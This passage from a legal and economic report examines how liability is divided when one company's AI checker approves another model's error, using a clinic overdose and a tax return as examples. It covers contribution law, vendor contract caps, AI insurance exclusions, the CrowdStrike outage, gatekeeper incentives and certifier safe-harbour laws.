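It seems fairer for Company B to bear the risk that A cannot pay than for the patient to bear it, because the patient was not at fault and had no say in choosing either company. The clinic is a better candidate than either, because it chose A. B can still object to joint and several liability, since it was 20% at fault but pays 40% of the loss when A is bankrupt, and would pay all of it if the clinic were bankrupt too. B may not even know which company wrote the draft, so it could hardly have checked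 A's finances.

### The law in England and the EU

English law generally makes each party that caused the same damage liable for all of it. The *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets whoever pays recover a "just and equitable" amount from anyone else liable for that damage, even if one party is liable in negligence and another in contract. The court can set that amount anywhere from nothing to a full refund. The Act has no formula for a bankrupt party's share, but the test is wide enough for a court to divide the 450,000 euros as in the table.

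Contribution is available only against someone who was liable to the injured person. The clinic can therefore probably claim it from B, but the accountant may not be able to. If neither A nor B owed the tax client a duty, the accountant initially bears all 900,000 euros, even if a court would have found them only 30% to blame. The accountant would have to rely on their contracts with the two companies to recover any of it.

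If the clinic settles with the patient in good faith, the Act allows it to claim contribution without proving that it was itself liable. Travers Smith's *Percy v Merriman White and Mayall* describes a case in which a law firm had settled with its client, and the Court of Appeal held that the settling party must still prove that the other party was liable. The clinic would therefore need B's records to prove that B was liable to the patient. If the patient had already sued B and lost, the clinic would be bound by whatever the court had decided in B's favour. A term in the clinic's contract with B can also limit or exclude contribution.

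Under the European Union's new product liability directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If the drafting model and the checker were both defective and A is bankrupt, the patient can claim all 900,000 euros from B. B could then seek a share from the clinic, but whether it gets one depends on national law.

The directive has one exception for small software companies. If A builds B's checker into its own product, A can agree by contract not to recover from B what it paid the patient, provided B was a small enterprise when it put the checker on the market. The patient can still claim against B. If every liable company is insolvent, a state may compensate the patient from a special fund, but it does not have to set one up.

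### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires courts to divide fault over AI decisions between "deployers and developers" according to their relative fault. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier AI law that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The Act does not itself create joint and several liability or change existing law on it.

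The rule covers only claims of unlawful discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans or health care, so it would not apply to the overdose or the tax return. Suppose instead that an employer uses A's model to rank job applicants and B's model to check the rankings for bias. B's model approves a ranking that unlawfully puts older applicants last, and those applicants sue.

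The Act does not mention checkers, but B could be a developer. Its model might itself be a covered system, because it processes applicants' data and its verdict affects the decision, or it might be a component that B made for use in such a system. In either case, B would bear its own share of the fault only if the employer used the model in a way that B had intended, advertised or agreed to. A developer and a deployer cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own acts onto each other.

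B falls outside the definition if someone built its component into the system without its knowledge. This could easily happen to a vendor that sells a general-purpose reviewer and lets customers write the instructions. The Act doesn't provide for B's 20% in that case. A court might divide it between A and the employer in proportion to their fault, which would raise A's share from 50% to 62.5% and the employer's from 30% to 37.5%. On a claim of 900,000, A would pay 112,500 more and the employer 67,500 more because of a mistake by B's model. The applicants could still try to sue B under other laws, which the Act leaves in place.

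B could also argue that its approval did not "materially influence" the decision because the employer would have used the ranking anyway, which is the same causation question in another form. Colorado's attorney general can make rules on what counts as material influence, including presumptions, but the rules were still an interim draft in October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the state to narrow the draft presumption (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

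The record-keeping rules may be more useful to claimants than the rule on fault. Developers must keep version identifiers and logs of changes for at least three years, and deployers must keep enough records to show that they complied. These records would make it easier to find out which version of each model was running when the harm occurred.

### How mock jurors assign the blame

In American courts, juries often set each party's percentage of fault. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment on how people divide fault when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them two of four short stories about accidental harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

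The participants divided the fault in three rounds. They first split it among the victim, the company supplying the AI, the person using the AI and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third round, they learned the rules for turning fault into money, saw a calculator convert their percentages into payments, and could change their answers.

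In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, 69 of 190 participants (36%) put some fault on the AI system in at least one story, not counting answers that failed an attention check. When these participants had to move that fault elsewhere, they gave some of it to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the supplier, in 71 of 97 answers (73%).

Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing the AI system and scaling up the other shares adds a little to the victim's. Even allowing for this, the victim or user gained more than their proportionate share in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant first gave the victim 10%, the supplier 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. Without the AI system, the same participant gave the victim 25%, the supplier 30% and the user 45%. The supplier's share fell even though the AI system was its own product. On a loss of 900,000, the victim would bear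 an extra 135,000.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors change their findings to get round a harsh rule. They told some participants, for example, that a victim at half or more of the fault would get nothing, or that a supplier at 51% could have to pay for everything. In the final round, only 10 of 258 answers under such rules crossed the threshold, against 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Together, the rules made findings on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more common, but none of the four rules had a clear effect by itself.

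Participants whose answers crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One raised the supplier's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming the supplier had promised to keep the data safe, though the story included no such promise. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless suppliers and users of generative AI. They argue that victims would then lose less when blame shifts to a user with no money, and that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich supplier pay. The evidence is better for the first point. For the 51% rule, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 15 points in findings that favour the victim. Participants also decided alone and online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case as a jury would. The proposal would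 not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

None of the stories included a checker. In the clinic case, jurors might blame both AI systems, A's for writing the overdose and B's for approving it. If they shifted that blame in the same way, some of it would go to the clinic, which used both models, and perhaps even to the patient.

### What percentage should a checker bear?

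No court seems to have set a percentage for a company whose AI model approved another's mistake, so B's 20% in the example is a guess. Each additional ten percentage points would cost B 90,000 euros, even if everyone could pay.

Courts generally look at how careless each party was and how much its carelessness contributed to the harm. In England, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Assessing contribution in damages*, they can also consider other factors but should give them only limited weight. Destroying its logs after the accident, for example, would probably add little to B's share, though it could make the rest of B's defence less believable.

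In the mock-juror study, participants generally put more fault on a party that had both a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. In the second round, a party that ranked higher on this scale received at least as much fault as one that ranked lower in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties ranked equally, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. B took on the job of finding overdoses and could have stopped this one, so jurors might well rank it level with A, but its share of the fault would still be very hard to predict.

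The clinic's lawyers could cite the equal three-way split in the Rembrandt notes case to argue that B should bear more than 20%, especially if B knew its miss rate and advertised its model as a replacement for a pharmacist. B would answer that A created the danger and the clinic was treating the patient, while B only failed to notice a mistake. B could add that it charged only a few cents for the check. That wouldn't excuse carelessness, but it might persuade a court that the clinic was more to blame for letting such a cheap check replace a person.

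## What do contracts and insurance change?

A court may assign 20% of the fault to company B, but B's contract with the clinic can limit how much the clinic recovers from B. Suppose the patient sues only the clinic, which pays the full 900,000 euros and then claims B's share of 180,000. If the contract caps B's liability at one year's fees, and the clinic paid B 24,000 euros that year, the clinic recovers 24,000 and bears the other 156,000.

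National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and 17% promise compliance with regulations, but it does not name the study behind these figures.

### What vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer decides whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The customer also accepts that nobody should rely on factual statements in the output without independently checking them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging accuracy.

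Vendors of checking tools disclaim accuracy too, although a clinic might reasonably think that company B's model provides this independent check. CodeRabbit's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) excludes liability for errors or omissions in the reviews by its AI code reviewer, which runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. CodeRabbit promises for 30 days that the product will work as documented, and offers a fix or a refund if it doesn't. DevReview, a smaller vendor, specifically rules out liability for "defects or vulnerabilities a review fails to identify".

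| Vendor | Most it owes a customer | Main exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees from the previous 12 months | Indemnities |
| OpenAI | Fees from the previous 12 months | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
| CodeRabbit | Fees from the previous 12 months | Intentional misconduct, intellectual property violations, indemnities |
| DevReview | Fees from the previous 12 months or 100 Australian dollars, whichever is more | Rights that Australian consumer law protects |

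All four also exclude indirect losses. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal liability, and the indemnities Anthropic, OpenAI and CodeRabbit give their customers are for intellectual property claims. Anthropic would defend the clinic if a publisher sued because Claude had copied its text, but not if a patient sued because Claude had approved an overdose.

Customers give indemnities as well. OpenAI's customers must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to applications they have built on its models, and the cap does not apply to this promise. If the clinic had built its own dosing application on OpenAI's models and the patient won 900,000 euros from OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the clinic for all of it. The claim might fail if OpenAI had been careless itself, because courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

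Some terms rule out the clinic's use. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but its users must always verify the information and must not base decisions about a patient mainly on the output. CodeRabbit forbids customers from using its reviews for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, or uploading medical data. A clinic that ignored such a ban would weaken its claim against the vendor and might owe the vendor damages.

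CodeRabbit also bars its customers from disclosing any benchmark results. If B had the same rule, a clinic that found B missed 40% of dose errors could not warn other clinics.

### Why the cap does not bind the patient

A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. The patient never accepted B's terms, so if B is liable to the patient in negligence or product liability, the patient can claim the full amount. CodeRabbit's agreement gives outsiders no rights under it, but an injured person can sue in negligence without contractual rights.

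American courts have let people sue vendors whose contracts were with another company. A federal judge found that Accenture, which ran computer systems for the Marriott hotel chain, had its own duty to Marriott's customers to prevent a data breach, according to the privacy association IAPP. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software had screened applications for employers. The judge let the case go ahead in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

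The patient's choice of defendant can therefore change who bears the loss. The table uses the earlier split of 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for the clinic. It assumes that the patient can recover the whole loss from any one party, that the clinic paid 60,000 euros in fees to A and 24,000 to B, and that the caps also cover claims for contribution.

| Whom the patient sues | A bears | B bears | Clinic bears |
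|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | 60,000 | 24,000 | 816,000 |
| B, if the cap protects only B | 450,000 | 180,000 | 270,000 |
| B, if the cap protects both sides | 450,000 | 426,000 | 24,000 |

B has no contract with A, so no cap limits what B can recover from A. In the last row, B's own cap lets it recover only 24,000 of the clinic's 270,000 share. Anthropic's and OpenAI's caps protect both sides, while CodeRabbit's protects only CodeRabbit. Anthropic's cap covers any damages related to its terms, including damages for negligence. But OpenAI's covers liability "under the Agreement", so a clinic could argue that it doesn't apply to a statutory claim for contribution.

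Like the clinic in the first row, the accountant usually pays the client in full and then can recover only as much as the two caps allow. Accountants who use these tools can protect themselves by capping their own liability to clients or negotiating better terms with the vendors.

A large customer may get those better terms. It could ask B to guarantee a maximum miss rate for a specified kind of error, keep its logs, and raise the liability cap for injuries. Raworth (2026) argues in *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden* that vendors should be responsible for making their output practical to check, for example by showing what the system never searched or could not read. Raworth's company sells a product built around this idea, but it would still be reasonable for a clinic to put the same requirement in its contract with B.

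### When a cap fails

The EU's new product liability directive does not let a company limit its liability to an injured person by contract. Anthropic's liability cap covers strict product liability, but under the directive it could limit only a customer's recovery, not an injured patient's.

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. This protects the patient more than the clinic. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a careless excavator driver killed a man, and the hire contract made the company that had hired the machine responsible for the driver. The Court of Appeal upheld that term because the Act protects victims and does not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them will pay.

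For other losses, a business's standard terms must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so an English council set its tax too low. ICL had capped its liability at £100,000 although it had £50 million of insurance, and the courts held the cap unreasonable. A clinic could make the same argument if B had plenty of insurance and a cap of 24,000 euros. But English courts often uphold caps between businesses with similar bargaining power, and the clinic may not be able to use the Act if foreign law governs the contract. Anthropic's terms for British customers, for example, are governed by Irish law and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin.

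German law is stricter about standard terms, even between businesses. A vendor generally cannot use them to exclude liability for gross negligence, or to cap liability for its main obligation below the loss it could typically foresee. The limit on caps covers faulty checks by a company that sells checks of AI output, because checking is its main obligation.

Many legal systems do not enforce liability caps in cases of gross negligence, but a single missed overdose would not amount to gross negligence. B might be grossly negligent if it knew that its model had stopped detecting overdoses in infants' schedules but kept using it to approve them.

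False advertising can also defeat a liability cap, because a vendor generally cannot use a contract to escape liability for fraud. If B knowingly published a false miss rate, the clinic could claim that B deceived it into buying. IAPP notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned vendors against exaggerated accuracy claims. In 2025 the Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although tests allegedly showed 53% accuracy on general writing. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records, over its claim of fewer than one severe error per 100,000. Pieces denied misleading anyone. No injured person received damages in either case, but a similar finding against B would help the clinic's case.

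### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024, the best-known recent failure of an automated check, shows what happens when a contract caps liability for a very large loss. It does not show how to split a loss between a producer and a separate checker, because CrowdStrike made both the update and the software that approved it.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects Windows computers from attacks and regularly receives new detection rules. The July rules used 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's automated checking program, the Content Validator, also expected 21, so it approved the rules. An AI model can approve another's mistake in the same way when their errors are correlated. CrowdStrike trusted the approval and sent the rules to customers without trying them on a small group first, and more than 8 million computers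 crashed.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at over $500 million, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging that the company had "circumvented the very testing and certification processes it advertised", according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's outdated systems and refusal of help for its slow recovery.

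In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, pointing to Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error (Stempel, Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. A Georgia court can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain that the claim could not succeed (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*).

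Transportation Today predicts that the contract's cap will limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta's best chance of avoiding the cap is to prove gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026.

Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it for negligence. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal law overrides state-law claims related to airline services, and an appeals court agreed in May 2026. That law would not block a patient's claim. The US transport department treated the cancellations as within Delta's control, according to an encyclopedia article, *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, so passengers had to seek redress from the airline. Like the clinic, Delta was the deployer and had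 to answer to the people it served while it argued with its vendor.

A liability cap limits damages but not the cost of disputing them. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and its next quarterly report together show about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after insurance, by April 2026, including the cost of government inquiries. CrowdStrike's settlement offers to customers were small by comparison, and its insurers are covering all of them.

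### Insurance that leaves out AI

Even if the cap does not limit the patient's claim, B may be unable to pay. Whether B is insured then matters as much as whether it is liable.

General liability insurance covers a business that injures outsiders or damages their property. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude harm arising out of generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury as well as harms such as defamation. Insurers decide whether to add the clauses, so two clinics using the same models could have different coverage.

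The wording applies to trained systems that can create content or responses. B could argue that a model that only returns "approved" creates nothing, but the same model can usually write text, and the overdose also arose out of A's draft. The clause would therefore threaten the clinic's insurance cover as well as B's.

Clinics and accountants rely mainly on professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in their work. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for these policies that applies to any use of AI. An accountant with that exclusion could have no cover for the wrong return, even if their own careless reading partly caused the error.

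A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover the loss, but the insurer can still dispute the claim. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance after the CrowdStrike outage. Its insurer refused to pay, arguing that third parties had already fully compensated the airline (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

Insurers worry about many losses happening at once. They can cover an overdose at one clinic because thousands of other clinics pay premiums and have no accident that year. But if B released a faulty update, its model could start approving overdoses on the same day at every clinic that uses it.

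### Specialist AI cover

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla, with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays for losses when a model performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it.

This kind of policy doesn't cover a model's ordinary mistakes. Suppose B's model missed 40% of dosing errors when the insurer tested it, and so approves 80 of the clinic's 200 wrong schedules. The policy wouldn't cover an injury caused by one of those 80, because the model performed as expected. If the miss rate rose to 55%, the model would approve 110 and the policy could pay out, but someone would still have to work out whether the fatal schedule was one of the extra 30.

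### When the certifier pays for failures

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that Schellman used to audit Intercom, and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. Similarly, fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they paid when electrical equipment burned buildings down.

TÜV Rheinland and S&P lost money on a wrong approval only if someone sued them and won. An insurer that relies on a certificate can lose money even if the audit was careful, so it has a direct reason to want the test to predict real harm.

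An invented example shows how strong that reason could be. If one in 400 approved dosing errors led to a claim that cost B 180,000 euros, the 80 approved errors in every 10,000 schedules would cost B 36,000 euros on average, or 3.60 euros per schedule. B can charge only a few cents for a check because the cap leaves most of that cost with the clinic. An insurer that covered B in full would have to charge roughly 3.60 euros per schedule plus its own costs, and could charge about half that if B halved its miss rate.

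Real arrangements are weaker than this. Schellman, the auditor, earns its fee whether or not the insurer later has to pay. Liability insurance pays only up to a limit and only when the insured company is legally liable, so a tax client with no claim against B would get nothing from it. The insurer can also protect itself by excluding dosing from coverage instead of testing for it.

Sellers of insured certificates argue that insurance will make AI safer, but they profit if customers believe it. Insurers that exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for it also profit if customers think the risk is large. Public records of claims paid on certified AI systems would be better evidence than either group's arguments.

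CrowdStrike already offers something similar for security. Customers of its Falcon Complete service get a limited warranty that pays certain costs if attackers break in, and CrowdStrike has insurance to cover those payments. By April 2026 it had reported no material costs from its warranties and indemnities. That could mean it misses few attacks or that the warranty's conditions are hard to meet. The warranty covers breaches, so it did not apply to the July 2024 outage.

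## Which rules would make a certifier check carefully?

A certifier earns its fee when it approves something and, unless it also insures the result, usually loses nothing when the approval is wrong. It often depends for income on the company it judges, as TÜV Rheinland did on PIP and rating agencies do on the sellers of debt. Its failures also come to light late. PIP used the wrong gel for more than seven years before inspectors found it. By then the certifier may be unable to pay. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued digital certificates for websites, went bankrupt in September 2011, weeks after news broke that intruders had used its systems to issue a false certificate for Google.

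Company B depends less on company A, because the clinic pays for the check. But a clinic that wants quick approvals may prefer a lenient checker, and A might hire B to advertise its drafts as independently verified. The other two problems may be worse for B's patients than for PIP's. Someone who reacts badly to a medicine may never learn that the dose was wrong, and a start-up that sells checks for a few cents may have little money.

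### Reputation, negligence and strict liability

The American law professor Reinier Kraakman gave gatekeeper theory its standard form in 1986. A gatekeeper has a reason to refuse approval to a client that misbehaves, because it gains little from one client's wrongdoing and could lose a reputation built with many clients.

Kraakman did not expect reputation to always be enough. He thought the law should make gatekeepers liable when ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoer and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to act, but only if they can reliably prevent the misconduct and detect it at a reasonable cost. B can detect many overdoses cheaply, but it may be unable to prevent them, because a clinic that dislikes B's rejections can switch to a more lenient vendor.

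Reputation also fails to make a gatekeeper careful if nobody can see its mistakes, as Langenbucher points out. A new firm has no reputation to lose, so it may do better by becoming known for generous certificates.

In 2001 another law professor, Frank Partnoy, proposed strict liability for gatekeepers in financial markets. A gatekeeper would pay a share of whatever the company it had vouched for owed to defrauded investors, even if the gatekeeper had been careful, so courts would no longer have to decide what a careful audit looks like. The gatekeeper could set its percentage in advance by contract, above a legal minimum.

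John Coffee of Columbia University replied in 2004 that he generally preferred negligence backed by public oversight. He also sketched his own strict liability rule, under which the gatekeeper would insure losses up to a multiple of the yearly fees it had earned from the client. Partnoy answered that a percentage of the loss was still the better limit.

The choice of cap matters for a company like B, which charges little and can do great harm. Suppose B earns 24,000 euros a year from the clinic. If one patient lost 900,000 euros, a cap of ten times B's annual fee would make B pay up to 240,000 euros, while a 5% share of the loss would be only 45,000. But if a faulty update injured 50 patients equally, the 5% share would grow to 2.25 million euros, while the fee-based cap would stay at 240,000 if it covered all the claims together. An insurer would find the fee-based cap easier to cover, but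 it would leave B with no further financial reason to prevent injuries beyond the first.

### Accreditation and disclosure first

Langenbucher argues that strict liability would be a poor fit for AI certifiers, even with such limits. Most certifiers examine one narrow matter, such as bias, and see only part of the system, so someone else could often prevent the harm more cheaply. The public may still read the certificate as approval of the whole product. Terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, so a certifier cannot know in advance what a court will treat as an error. She expects certifiers to respond by demanding too many precautions.

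She would start with accreditation. Certifiers would have to prove their competence and independence under rules like those for notified bodies, and clients dealing with them would need people who understand both the law and the technology. Certifiers would also publish their testing methods in general terms and report each client's result in a short certificate or score that doesn't expose the client's secrets. She accepts that rivals could copy published methods and that standards might become fixed too early. Producers could also tune their systems to a published test, as ABN Amro did with S&P's model.

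Her objections to strict liability are weaker in company B's case, because pharmacists largely agree on what counts as a tenfold overdose and B's model sees the whole schedule. In the EU, B is probably already strictly liable to injured patients, with no cap. Her disclosure proposal would still suit B well, since B could publish its miss rate for each kind of dosing error. Some vendors now forbid their customers to publish any test results.

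Accreditation on its own is a weak safeguard. TÜV Rheinland was an approved notified body throughout the years in which it missed PIP's fraud.

### Why the market may supply too little checking

Companies can check too little even if everyone is honest. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model an economy in which AI keeps lowering the cost of doing a task, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Companies can then afford to automate work that they cannot afford to check. They use the results unchecked because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. The economists call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the models share blind spots.

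In the invented clinic example, B's model approves 80 wrong schedules in every 10,000. If one in 400 of those causes a 900,000-euro injury, the average harm is 18 euros per schedule. Suppose a more thorough check would cost 2 euros more per schedule and cut the 80 errors to 50. It would prevent 6.75 euros of harm per schedule, so it is worth the extra cost.

But if B expects to bear 20% of each loss, the better check saves it only 1.35 euros, which is less than the check costs. With a 5% share, B would save 34 cents. Ordinary negligence law doesn't make the check worthwhile for B, because B is liable only for the 30 errors that the better check would have caught, and patients must find out about them and prove their case. B would have a financial reason to add the check only if it expected to bear at least about 30% of the losses.

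Catalini and colleagues rightly want liability rules that make companies bear rare, large losses. Their model is theoretical, though, and its assumption that verification will remain limited by human time may be too pessimistic. Models that check other models' work have quickly become better at catching software bugs, but they still make many of the same errors.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that certifiers respond to incentives comes from a field experiment on factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy a report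 for as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it usually cost to take the readings, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. They included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, and randomly chose half of the plants in each region for the new rules:

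- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

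Under the old rules, repeat visits to plants showed that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules cut these false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

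About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution had also fallen at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop compared with the usual differences between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, so honest reports would have achieved less without enforcement.

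Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The results only partly apply to AI, because Gujarat's auditors knew how to take a reading but often reported a false one, whereas B's model may miss an overdose however B is paid. Money can still affect what B does beforehand, such as how much it tests the model and which setting it sells.

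AI evaluation often works more like the old Gujarat system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's own agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). It also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. The funding leaves the inquiry open to suspicion of bias, though it does not show that METR was biased. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, similar to Gujarat's central pool.

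### Which mistakes would cost company B money?

Lawmakers can choose among several liability rules for certifiers. The table compares what company B would owe the patient under each, assuming its wrong approval contributed to the injury.

| Rule | B tested its model well, but it missed the overdose | B carelessly sold a cheap setting | B knew its model had stopped detecting overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|
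| Strict liability | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Presumption of fault | Pays unless it proves that it took care | Pays | Pays |
| Ordinary negligence | Pays nothing | Pays if the patient proves carelessness | Pays if the patient proves it |
| Gross negligence only | Pays nothing | Usually pays nothing | Pays if the patient proves it |
| Certificate as in Ohio's bill | Pays nothing | Usually pays nothing | Pays if the patient has very strong proof |

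### A certificate that protects its holder

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets a stated condition, such as holding a certificate. Fathom, an American advocacy organisation, has promoted a version that relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that a state would license to assess AI systems. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains that companies would volunteer for certification against a higher standard of care in exchange for protection from some liability. The appeal is that companies would accept outside testing that no law requires.

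California adopted the verifiers without the protection, which shrank over the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early version gave a certified AI system a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next gave its developer only a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit that follows an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

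The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing verifiers, and companies do not have to use a verifier. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Verifiers may take market-rate fees from the companies they assess if the payment does not depend on the result. That condition would have done little in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to please clients they wanted to keep, whatever their contract terms.

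The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would give certificate holders much more protection. A certificate would create a presumption against liability for injuries and property damage that arise from a risk the verifier checked. The patient could overcome it only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard of proof than usual in civil cases. The patient would have to prove that the defendant caused the injury by doing something on a list that includes acting recklessly, misleading the verifier and hiding known shortcomings, but not ordinary carelessness.

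If A's and B's models both held certificates, the patient might be able to claim only against the clinic. The clinic might also rely on the presumption, which is not limited to developers. If that defence succeeded, the patient would bear the whole 900,000 euros. The presumption does not cover purely financial losses, so the rule would be harder on people who were physically hurt than on people like the tax client.

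A state could avoid this by requiring certificate holders to pay into a compensation fund, or to carry insurance that pays without proof of fault. The Ohio bill requires neither, and it does not make the verifier liable. It does require the attorney general to revoke the verifier's licence if a certified model causes a material harm of the kind the certificate was meant to prevent, unless it is in the public interest to give the verifier a chance to correct the problem.

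That penalty is harsh and pays the patient nothing. Every checker misses some errors, so a body that certified B's model could lose its licence after the first serious overdose, even if the model's miss rate was what the certificate allowed. Sensible verifiers would therefore avoid certifying models for dosing.

Other states have moved more slowly. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia passed a law in April 2026 requiring a legislative commission to study the idea, and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme.

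Illinois requires audits instead of rewarding them. SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted, requires developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The audits cover plans for preventing catastrophes, so they would not help the patient or the tax client.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations have complained that AI auditors are accountable to no one and argued that they should face legal consequences for negligence. Their letter is quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators. Neither California's new law nor Ohio's bill creates a right to sue a careless verifier.

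### Presuming that the certifier was at fault

The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, which covers companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures and websites, puts the burden on the certifier instead. People who rely on a certificate often have no contract with its issuer, much like B's patient.

Under Article 13, an issuer is liable for damage it causes, intentionally or negligently, by breaking the regulation. The injured person or company normally has to prove the negligence. But if the issuer has "qualified" status, which requires an outside assessment and official supervision, the issuer has to prove it was not negligent. Qualified issuers must also have enough money or insurance to pay claims. Companies accept these burdens because the status has legal benefits. For example, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.

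Under a similar rule, B would have to show that it had tested the model on doses, chosen a sensible setting and acted on warning signs. The patient would no longer have to work out from B's files what B should have done. Article 13 does not require a physical injury, so a rule modelled on it could also help the tax client. An eIDAS issuer is not liable for uses beyond the limits it announces, provided that third parties can recognise those limits, so B might still exclude liability for infants' doses by marking its approvals "adults only".

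However, Article 13 applies only when an issuer has broken one of the regulation's detailed duties. No such duties exist for companies that check AI output, so lawmakers would have to write them, perhaps through the accreditation rules that Langenbucher proposes. Qualified status is also voluntary, so a vendor of checking models would have little reason to seek it without some advantage, such as letting clinics use the approval to meet a legal requirement.

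### Liability only for gross negligence

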